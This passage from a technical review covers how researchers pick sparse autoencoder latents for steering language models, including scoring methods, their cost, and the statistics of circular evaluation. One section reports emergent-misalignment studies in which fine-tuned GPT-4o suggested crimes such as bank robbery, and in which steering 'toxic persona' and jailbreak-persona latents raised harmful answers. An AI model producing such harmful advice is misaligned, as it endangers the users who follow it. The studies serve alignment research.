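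A larger effect is also not necessarily a better edit, because the experiment counted a drop in the answer's probability the same as a rise and didn't measure side effects. Adding up single-latent estimates also doesn't account for interactions between latents. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradients predicted that ablating either the FDFI set or the attribution set would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

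### Probes still find candidates

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a different design to reach a similar conclusion about probes. They gave Gemma 2 9B true and false statements and instructed it to answer wrongly. They then ranked the SAE's latents once by how closely each decoder direction aligned with an existing linear probe for truth, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12% of the top 100 latents appeared in both lists.

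Ablating 16 latents at a time showed which lists mattered for the answer.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6 |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1 |
| Gradient only | 5.4 |
| Random | 0.8 |

Choosing latents with the probe and accounting for how strongly each one fires produced the best set. Gradients alone did no better than alignment alone. This is consistent with the results for intervention attribution, which multiplies the gradient by the edit. A latent can have a large gradient but almost never fire, so ablating it usually changes nothing.

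Removing the probe's entire direction from the activation changed 18.1% of the answers, but the latents involved did not control honesty. Editing the latents that ranked high on both lists made the model more inclined to answer "False", regardless of the facts. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

A latent that responds very selectively to a concept may still have little influence on the model's behavior. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten latents that each respond to a particular name. The latent for "Sid" had the highest selectivity ratio, 321 to 1, but one of the three smallest effects when ablated. Across the ten, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. With so few latents, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most selective latents are the best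 ones to edit.

A latent may also track something more superficial than its label suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Most responded strongly when the researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into unrelated text. The researchers recommend treating such correlations as hypotheses to test by intervention.

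Guo, Li and Chen likewise regard discovery scores as useful for finding candidates. They used FDFI for this, and the sets it selected were competitive with those chosen by attribution at changing the answers. A score can narrow thousands of latents to a list short enough to test, even if it ranks the latents on that list unreliably.

### Altering the input

Changing the network's input gives better evidence of what a latent responds to than observing correlations does, and it doesn't require editing any latents. A latent that is active when a self-driving car brakes might respond to red lights, low speed or an upcoming turn, because all three often accompany braking. If a traffic light in the image is changed from green to red while the speed and route stay the same, any change in the latent must come from the image.

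*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out the reasoning in terms of brain recordings. If a stimulus and a brain signal are associated, the stimulus may affect the signal, the signal may affect the stimulus, or some third factor may affect both. When experimenters assign the stimulus at random, only the first explanation remains. They can't randomly assign a person's response, so a third factor may still explain an association between a brain signal and a later response.

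Altering the input therefore shows that the input affects an SAE latent, but not that the latent affects the behavior. In the opening example, an altered input that raises both numbers from 1 to 2 also raises the output from 1 to 2. The first number changes with the output, but editing that number has no effect on the output. Testing whether a latent affects the behavior requires changing the latent itself.

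Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested both links in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their driving model takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right, then proposes 50 paths and picks one. They trained an SAE with 384 latents on the model's internal state just before it proposes the paths.

They then used an image-editing model to alter scenes while keeping the recent motion and the instruction fixed. The edits included turning 193 green lights red and adding 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving ahead to a full stop. For each kind of edit, they found the latents that responded most, raised those latents directly on other runs and measured how much the planned braking changed.

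The direction of a latent's effect on braking matched expectations in 61% of cases. Latents that became more active when a reason to stop appeared tended to increase braking, but the correlation between a latent's response to the image and its effect on braking was only 0.172. An editor who relied on the image test alone would have changed braking in the wrong direction about two times in five.

The researchers also compared steering with passive correlation, using 270 latents. For braking, the sign of a latent's natural correlation matched the sign of its steering effect in 56.7% of cases, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.434. That correlation was 0.686 for sideways movement and −0.289 for path curvature. The image test covered only the most responsive latents, so the results don't establish whether altered images or passive correlations are the better way to choose latents,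 and stronger evidence about one step in the process doesn't guarantee a better prediction of the overall effect.

The image editor also made unintended changes. In one scene it added a stop sign but deleted some parked cars, so a latent that changed might have responded to the sign or to the missing cars. Raising the best latent for braking increased planned braking in every scene the researchers tested. But they measured only planned paths and never let the model drive, so they don't know how a car would behave once the edited plan changed what the camera sees.

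## Choosing latents by the effect of a trial edit

Making an edit is the surest way to learn what it does. A *trial edit* changes one candidate latent to measure the effect before researchers choose the final set. Zhang and colleagues used trial edits when they steered each of their candidates alone. Unlike a correlation, the result depends on what the later layers do with the latent. But every latent needs its own run of the model, so researchers want a test that uses little enough compute to repeat thousands of times and still predicts how well the latent will steer.

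### The output score

Arad and colleagues reduce the trial to a single prediction of the next token. They calculate a latent's *output score* in four steps:

1. *List the tokens that the latent favors.* Convert its decoder direction straight into token scores, using the model's final normalization and output matrix. This shortcut, called the *logit lens*, skips all the layers in between. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
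2. *Give the model a neutral prompt.* They use "In my experience,", which doesn't point to any particular topic.
3. *Amplify the latent.* Take the value of the most active latent, multiply it by ten, and add the result to the candidate. Even a latent that was inactive on the prompt is now strongly active.
4. *Check the prediction.* Of the 20 favored tokens, find the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token.

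If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the edit − P without it

The rank hardly affects the score, because a token with probability 0.01 can't rank lower than 100th. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in parentheses is at least 0.9996 for such a token. The score is therefore almost exactly the probability that one favored token gains. A latent that raises "hair" to 0.8 scores about 0.8, but one that gives each of its 20 tokens a probability of 0.04 scores only about 0.04, although the total is the same. Favored tokens are usually very unlikely after a neutral prompt, so Arad and colleagues skip the unedited run and use one pass per latent.

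### Input scores and output scores

The *input score* measures whether a latent responds to the tokens it favors. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and note the token with the highest activation in each. The score, which requires no trial edit, is the share of these tokens that are also on the latent's list of 20 favored tokens.

Latent 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to forms of the word "primary", which are also the tokens it favors. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 favors forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model complete "She saw a" as a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

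Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and steering those that did often produced words that commonly appear with the word the latent promotes, instead of the word itself. For example, steering a latent for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

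Latents in the middle layers may still be useful for steering despite their low scores. The logit lens skips the later layers, which might turn a middle-layer latent into a change of tone or attitude that no list of 20 tokens captures. Finding such a latent would require a different test.

### Do high output scores mean better steering?

In a first test, Arad and colleagues steered the latents on 50 neutral openings and counted how many favored tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents, and rose to 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random did not change the average. Among late-layer latents alone, the filter raised the average from about 0.8 to a similar level, so the improvement did not come only from selecting late layers.

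However, this test counts the same tokens that define the score, and a latent that makes "hair" likely after one opening will probably do so after others. The count also doesn't show whether the model wrote a sensible sentence about hair or repeated the word 20 times, although the researchers reduced this problem by choosing strengths that balanced the count against fluency.

AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, provides stronger evidence because it scores the text against a description of the concept. It pairs each concept with a latent and gives the edited model ordinary instructions. An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it addresses the instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.0, while their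 ordinary average is 1.5.

Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they chose the steering strength on five instructions and measured the result on five others. The table compares the scores with published AxBench results for prompting and for ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from examples of the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
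|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that the paper highlights is relative to AxBench's own SAE scores, 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues got higher scores than these before any filtering, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Even after filtering, editing with the latents scored only about half as high as asking for the concept in the prompt.

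The filtered averages also cover only the concepts that remain. Suppose four concepts have steering scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.3. Dropping the two worst raises the average to 0.5 without improving any edit. The output score helps predict which latents will steer well, but it helps with a particular concept only if there are several candidate latents for it. The comparison with ReFT-r1 also makes the SAE look better than it is, because ReFT-r1 was scored on every concept.

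### Change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, drop the list of favored tokens altogether. They measure how much a trial edit changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

ΔC = log p₀ − log p₁

Here p₀ is the model's highest token probability before the edit, and p₁ is the highest afterward. The general formula averages over the k most likely tokens, but the researchers set k to 1. They use the prompt "From my experience," and multiply the latent's value by ten. Multiplication leaves an inactive latent at zero, so the test can't distinguish between latents that are inactive on this prompt.

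If an edit raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. A drop from 0.2 to 0.05 gives +1.39. The researchers look for large values in either direction, regardless of which token is on top. An edit that replaces "I" at 0.2 with "hair" at 0.2 therefore has a ΔC of zero, even though it has changed the subject. An edit that raises the probability of a meaningless token to nearly 1 looks very promising by this measure.

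The researchers looked beyond favored tokens because interpretability was only weakly linked to steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had an AI judge write a description of a latent from sample texts, then use it to guess which of 14 other texts activated the latent. They measured steering with AxBench's method. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable SAE also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in the densest ones.

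These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether, within one SAE, the latents that are easiest to describe are better or worse to edit. An SAE's interpretability also didn't predict how much it would gain from selecting latents by ΔC (correlation −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07).

Selection by ΔC beat selection by output score on all three models.

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
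|---|---|---|---|
| All tested latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score. The averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall, so the larger figure may come from averaging the gains of individual SAEs. The researchers also formed several subsets by ΔC for each SAE, tested them all for steering and kept the best one, so part of the gain may come from choosing a subset after seeing the steering scores. The higher averages also leave out the latents that the test rejected, as with Arad and colleagues' filter.

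### Predicting steerability from the decoder

Both tests use a single strong edit, but a latent that has no effect at one strength may have one at another, so finding the right strength usually means trying several. *Look Before You Steer* examines how much of this trial and error can be replaced by using the SAE's weights. The study tested eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts, or 800 answers per latent, and recorded the lowest strength that raised refusals by ten percentage points.

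As noted in the discussion of NIFS, latents with many close neighbors among the decoder directions tended to need less strength, which is useful for deciding what to try first. Given one latent that needs a strength of 3 or less and one that needs more, predictions based mainly on geometry rank the two correctly 61 to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. They are much less accurate for the strength itself, explaining at most 7% of the variation. This is partly because the grid of strengths is coarse, and most latents in the main Gemma 2 2B experiment needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

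The density of a latent's neighbors, a geometric measure, also predicted the edit strength needed better than a weak trial edit did. In a 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the strength needed had a rank correlation of −0.44 with neighbor density and −0.34 with the change in refusals at strength 1. A weak trial edit can miss a latent because the latent may respond little at low strength and then sharply at higher strength.

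In Qwen3-8B, however, geometry did not predict the strength needed among the 98 latents that reached the threshold. The latents that never reached it tended to have closer neighbors, the opposite of what one would expect from the other models. The study also covers only refusals, which it detects by phrases such as "I cannot". This method found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, and it missed more when strong steering garbled the text.

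Candidates could also be found without geometry. The researchers first kept the 300 latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then made a trial edit to each and discarded those that barely changed the model's predictions. This check is lenient, since an edit only has to shift half a percentage point of probability between tokens. All 300 latents for Llama 3.1 8B passed it, and all 300 later reached the refusal threshold. Without random latents for comparison, it's unclear whether the selection worked well or whether any strong enough edit makes that model refuse more.

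### Persona latents: a shortlist, then trial edits

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) combines an activation-based score with trial edits to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Asked for ways to make money quickly, one of these models suggested robbing a bank.

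The researchers wanted to know which of 2.1 million latents in a middle layer were responsible. They measured misalignment on 44 prompts, as the share of coherent answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their search had two stages:

1. *Shortlist by activation.* Average each latent over the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and rank latents by the increase. The researchers averaged this increase over nine fine-tuned models and kept the top 1,000 latents.
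2. *Rank by steering.* Add each latent's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment. Then try 15 strengths for each of these, use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten latents that control misalignment most strongly.

The researchers number latents by their first-stage rank, which makes it easy to see what the second stage changed. The strongest latent for steering was number 10, which they call the "toxic persona" latent. It responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts for the model to play a character without rules. The other nine were numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, and several concern sarcasm.

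Only one of the final ten latents was among the ten whose activation rose most, and it ranked tenth. Four were among the top 100. The first stage still removed more than 99.9% of the latents.

Subtracting the final latents' directions from the fine-tuned models also reduced misalignment, so these latents influence the behavior in those models as well as in the original. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning, and found several that are connected to a helpful assistant persona and influence aligned behavior.

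The search depends on already having prompts that reveal the misbehavior. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the first stage on examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the final ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. Even with fine-tuning examples in the first stage, the second stage would still need a way to recognize the misbehavior.

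### A repeat in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they took the 200 latents with the largest increases in activation in each of three areas of bad advice, then read descriptions of the latents and chose those related to jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes. They also included safety-related latents whose activation had fallen. Of the 126 latents they chose, 25 caused misalignment when steered. A latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with how well it steered.

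They also steered 50 random latents from the same shortlists in three of the models, which separates how much the descriptions help from how much the activation ranking helps. The table shows the average misalignment rate at each latent's best strength, with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Latents steered | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by description | 4.63% | 2.22% | 3.28% |
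| Random, from the same shortlist | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.20% |

The random latents almost never worked, so a large rise in activation is weak evidence on its own. Reading descriptions helped a great deal, although promising latents were also tested at extra strengths in the sweep, which gave them more chances of a high result. This is consistent with the weak link between interpretability and steering, because Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how accurately a description predicts when a latent fires, while Vetter and colleagues used the content of descriptions to choose latents for a particular behavior.

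A few latents have much stronger effects than the averages suggest. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a latent for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only a trial edit could have shown that this latent was exceptional, since most of the latents with equally relevant descriptions had little effect.

### What the tests cost

One set of recordings is enough to calculate a correlation or a difference in activation for every latent, but trial edits need more compute for each additional latent, prompt and strength.

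| Test | Work per latent | Time for an SAE with 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Compare its direction with the others | No model runs |
| Output score | One prediction | About 27 hours on one GPU |
| Full steering score | Texts at six strengths, rated by an AI judge | About 100 days on two GPUs |

The output-score figure is based on the six seconds per latent that Arad and colleagues report. The last row is scaled up from the 15 hours that Wang, Hu and colleagues needed to evaluate 100 latents for Gemma 2 2B, and the judge would cost about $800 more. Change in token confidence also needs only one edited prediction per latent, plus one unedited prediction that all latents can share.

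Even six seconds per latent is too slow for the largest SAEs, since scoring all 2.1 million of OpenAI's latents would take almost five months on one GPU. The two-stage search tested only 1,600 settings, 1,000 in the first sweep and 600 in the second. Testing all 15 strengths would have required 15,000 settings for the whole shortlist, or 31.5 million for every latent.

Shortlisting latents by activation reduces the number of trial edits, but it excludes latents that control the behavior without becoming more active. Using a single fixed strength in the first sweep can also eliminate latents that only work at a higher or lower strength. Steering a random sample of latents from outside the shortlist would give a rough estimate of how many good latents the first stage misses.

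Gradient attribution can narrow the list of latents with less compute than trial edits. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the gradient estimate of an edit's effect had the right sign for 712 of 756 combinations of latent and task, even when the edit was ten standard deviations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) follows OpenAI's two-stage search with an attribution method. CorrSteer, by Cho and colleagues, first selects latents by correlation and can then prune the set by testing it.

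### When a large effect is the wrong effect

A trial edit shows that a latent affects what the test measures, which may not be the target behavior. The output score and ΔC measure one token after one neutral phrase, and neither involves the target behavior. A latent that makes the model say "sorry" could have a high output score without making the model refuse harmful requests.

Strong edits make this confusion more likely because they can damage the text. At high strength, the "hair" latent made the model repeat "hair" endlessly. The latent's output score is high, and a model stuck in a loop usually assigns the next token a very high probability, so ΔC can be large too. OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent answers and AxBench's fluency rating both guard against this.

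A test of the target behavior can still be too broad. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while sarcasm latent 31 could increase factual errors. The latent with the highest overall misalignment score would therefore be a poor choice for someone who wanted to reduce false statements. Scoring each kind of misbehavior separately would give a different ranking.

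It also matters whether the trial edit induces or suppresses the behavior. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently reduce it in the misaligned models. A model can produce the same behavior through several mechanisms, and suppressing one it isn't using changes little. If the goal is to suppress a behavior, the trial edit should also try to suppress it in a model that already shows it.

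An edit can also have a large effect on every prompt but little effect on average. Suppose it raises a model's preference for refusing by 2 units on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. The average size of the change is 2, but the average change is zero. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this inconsistency for 300 latents in each of four language models. Duan also counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

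Duan then tried to predict both side effects without steering, from statistics such as how often a latent fires together with others and how crowded its neighborhood is. In GPT-2 small, the latents he predicted to be cleaner were more consistent and disturbed fewer other latents when tested on new latents and texts. The clear benefit was consistency in Pythia 70M and fewer disturbed latents in Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma 2 2B showed only a partial benefit. His main measure of consistency ignores the sign of the effect, so a latent can score well even if it pushes the same tokens up on some prompts and down on others, as with the split-stable score.

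Crowding was the leading predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small. Close neighbors make a latent easier to steer when they contribute to the target behavior, but may cause side effects when they don't. *Look Before You Steer* did not measure side effects, so it is still unclear whether the latents that need the least steering strength also cause the most.

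## What goes wrong when the same data select and evaluate

Selecting latents by correlation, gradient estimate or trial edit means comparing many of them and keeping those with the best scores. Every score is partly luck, so this favors latents that scored well by chance. Evaluating the chosen latents on the same prompts or rollouts, which is called *circular evaluation*, therefore tends to overstate how good they are. An SAE has so many latents that circular evaluation can make pure noise look like a strong result.

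### The best correlation among unrelated latents

Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that testing 32,000 latents for a link to sentiment may turn up hundreds that seem related, most of them by chance. How strong these chance links get depends on the number of samples and latents.

Suppose that no latent has any real relation to the behavior. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, treats chance correlations as a problem in geometry, which makes their typical size easy to work out. Once we subtract the averages, the n behavior measurements form an arrow in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The n values of a latent form another arrow, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two. The squared cosines between an arrow and n − 1 perpendicular axes always add up to 1, so for a randomly pointing arrow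 each one averages 1/(n − 1). A chance correlation therefore has a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1)

This is 0.016 for 4,000 samples and 0.097 for 108, the numbers that Cho and colleagues used for a knowledge test and for HarmBench.

A search returns the largest correlation, not a typical one. If each of m independent latents has a small chance p of exceeding some threshold, the chance that none of them does is about e^(−mp). This is one half when mp is 0.69, so for 16,384 latents p is 0.000042 and the threshold is 3.93 standard deviations above zero. The largest correlation will therefore typically be about 0.06 with 4,000 samples and 0.38 with 108. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution, whose slightly thinner tails lower the 0.38 to 0.37.

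The common latent in the earlier scoring example had a correlation of 0.20. With 4,000 samples, that would be far above the largest correlation expected by chance, but with 108, many unrelated latents would rank ahead of it. The number of latents matters much less than the number of samples. Searching all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, or about 426,000 latents, would raise the largest chance correlation only to 0.07 with 4,000 samples and 0.43 with 108.

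These figures assume that all latents are active, that they are independent of one another, and that their values and the behavior measure are roughly normal. Real latents overlap, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones and the maximum falls. Zhang proves that for a large number of latents, however they overlap, the maximum is very unlikely to exceed

√(1 − m^(−2/(n − 2)))

or 0.07 and 0.41 in the two cases. This ceiling requires independent samples and a normally distributed behavior measure.

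Rare latents can raise or lower the maximum correlation. If half of the 108 prompts show the behavior, a latent that fires equally strongly on just two prompts can't have a correlation above 0.14. With a continuous measure, a single outlier can raise the correlation. If one rollout's speed is five standard deviations above the average, any latent that fires only on that rollout has a correlation of 5/√107, or 0.48, with speed.

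Similarity between neighboring time steps also raises the maximum, because it reduces the effective number of samples. The 1,500-step rollout discussed earlier was worth only about 30 independent samples. If all 16,384 latents change as slowly as the behavior, the maximum among unrelated latents will typically be about 0.65.

Enkhbayar allowed for chance by comparing latents with artificial copies called *knockoffs*, which mimic the correlations among the real latents but are built without the labels. Of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, 129 predicted the sentiment of 4,096 sentences better than their copies did, by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a latent weakly related to sentiment could also fail the test because there was too little data.

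### Combining chance winners

Keeping several latents makes the problem worse. Suppose we measure 1,000 latents that are pure noise on 100 samples and keep the ten with the highest correlations. The standard deviation of a chance correlation is 1/√99, or about 0.10. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten latents' correlations average about 0.27.

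Now put the ten on a common scale and add them up. In this sample each one resembles the behavior a little, and these resemblances add up, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel. For K latents that each have correlation r with the behavior and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation of the sum is

R = K·r / √(K + K(K − 1)·r²)

For K = 10 and r = 0.27, this is 2.7/√16.6, or 0.66. On fresh data, the expected correlation of the sum is zero.

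Choosing the weights to fit the data would raise the 0.66 further. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) simulated picking the best weighted set of up to ten variables from 1,000 noise variables, and showed how chance correlation grows with the size of the set. They also used a standard L1-penalized method to fit the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. The method kept 25 measurements, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. They argue that even such a close fit means little until someone compares it with the best fit that 25 unrelated measurements could achieve.

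### Real latents also look better than they are

The latent that scores highest in a search may be related to the behavior, but less strongly than its score suggests. Suppose ten latents all have a true correlation of 0.30 with the behavior, and we measure them on 100 samples. The measured correlations scatter around 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the highest is typically about 0.44. The latent with that score tracks the behavior no better than the other nine, and its correlation will probably fall back toward 0.30 on fresh data. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

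The size of the fall depends on how much the true correlations vary compared with the noise. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

expected true correlation = measured correlation × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

When τ is 0.1 and the measured correlation is 0.40, the estimated true correlation is about 0.20 with 100 samples and 0.39 with 4,000.

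Selection can also create false differences between real effects. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) simulated brain scans in which one region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They used a strict test to find where the response to A exceeded the response to D, then compared A with B in that area on the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, A seemed significantly stronger than B because the selection had favored places where noise raised the response to A. A correct test would find this difference about five times.

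The same could happen when someone selects latents that respond more to harmful requests than to small talk. On the selection prompts, those latents may also seem to respond more to harmful requests than to medical questions, even if they respond equally to both in general.

### Why averaging over splits does not help

Das and colleagues' split-stable score guards against selecting latents that score well because of a few unusual rollouts. But the selected latent's average is still inflated, because the selection used every group of rollouts.

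If we divide 108 samples into four equal groups, a chance correlation within a group has a standard deviation of 1/√26, or 0.196. Averaging the four signed correlations halves this to 0.098, almost the same as for all 108 samples together. The highest average among 16,384 latents unrelated to the behavior will therefore still be about 0.37. Penalizing inconsistency changes which latent is selected, but the new latent's correlations are strong and consistent across groups only by chance.

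*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) shows that cancer researchers made a similar mistake with gene data. In one study, Xiong and colleagues used all their tissue samples to pick three genes, then randomly divided the samples into training and test sets 200 times and averaged the test errors. The average error was 10.7% for telling colon tumors from normal tissue and zero for telling two kinds of leukemia apart. When the choice of genes is repeated without the test samples, the estimated errors are about 15% and 5%. Every test sample had already influenced the original choice of genes, so more random divisions would not have corrected the estimates.

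Ambroise and McLachlan also shuffled the labels of the 62 colon samples, so that none of the 2,000 genes had a real relation to the labels. They chose genes using all the samples, then trained a classifier on all but one sample, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every sample. Averaged over 20 shuffles, the error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they chose the genes without using the test samples, the estimated error rose to between 40% and 45%, as expected when there is nothing to learn.

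### Brain scans and a retracted result

Brain imaging has a selection problem much like the one with SAE latents. A scan measures activity at around 100,000 points, called *voxels*, and researchers often analyze only those that respond to their experiment.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested a common version of this procedure on scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and performing one of two tasks. They used all the scans to select voxels that distinguished between any two conditions, and only afterward divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the task more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But they got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

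Keeping the test data out of the selection lowered accuracy on the random numbers to 50%. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object stayed at about 75%. The circular analysis had therefore given similar scores to a real effect and to one for which the correct analysis found no evidence.

The researchers then checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They don't conclude that the papers' main claims are wrong, because some distortions may be small or may not affect those claims.

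A 2017 study led by Marcel Just made the well-known claim, which did not hold up, that brain scans could distinguish young people with suicidal thoughts from others with 91% accuracy. The study used scans of 17 people in each group, made while they thought about 30 words. The final classifier used only six of the words and five of about 25 brain regions. There are about 32 billion ways to make such a choice. A step-by-step search tries only a tiny share of them, but this one had just 34 people to test them on.

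Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, reanalyzed the data with different inputs.

| Words and regions used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The study's selected words and regions | 91 |
| Selected words, all regions | 65 |
| All words, selected regions | 59 |
| All words, all regions | 41 |
| Words and regions from a new step-by-step search | 32 |

They consider only the version with all words and regions unbiased. That version is also a harder task, because uninformative words and regions add noise, so the inflation may be smaller than the 50-point gap between 91% and 41%. Leaving out one person makes that person's group the smaller one in the training data, which pushes a classifier with no information toward the wrong answer, so the results below 50% don't mean that the scans predict the opposite.

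Just, Pan and colleagues withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* (2023). According to the notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the classifier's features "were tuned to that particular dataset".

### Choosing latents before splitting the data

The most direct form of circular evaluation is to report the score used to choose the latents as if it were a result. Someone might write that the selected latents correlate at 0.66 with refusals, when they calculated that correlation on the same prompts they used to select the latents. Training accuracy has the same weakness. Enkhbayar reports that a classifier built on SAE latents reached 77.4% accuracy and takes this as evidence of a real signal, but that accuracy was measured on the classifier's training sentences.

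A less obvious form is to choose latents on all the data before splitting it, as in the gene and brain studies. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much this and four other common mistakes inflate scores. The study made 600 comparisons between a correct analysis and a flawed one on the same split, using eight datasets and three kinds of classifier. The score was the *AUC*, the percent chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

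To test feature selection, Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset and kept the 25 columns most related to the label. Choosing them before splitting the data raised the AUC by an average of 1.93 points, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 3.39. This increase is far smaller than in the brain studies, partly because four of the datasets were so easy that correct analyses already scored above 98. Sharma also had only a few hundred columns to choose from, so fewer could match the label by chance than in an SAE.

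Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found much larger effects. They predicted three traits from the connections between brain regions in a dataset of 424 to 605 people, keeping 5% of the connections. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values.

| Trait | Correct analysis | Connections chosen before splitting | 20% of people duplicated |
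|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Matrix reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

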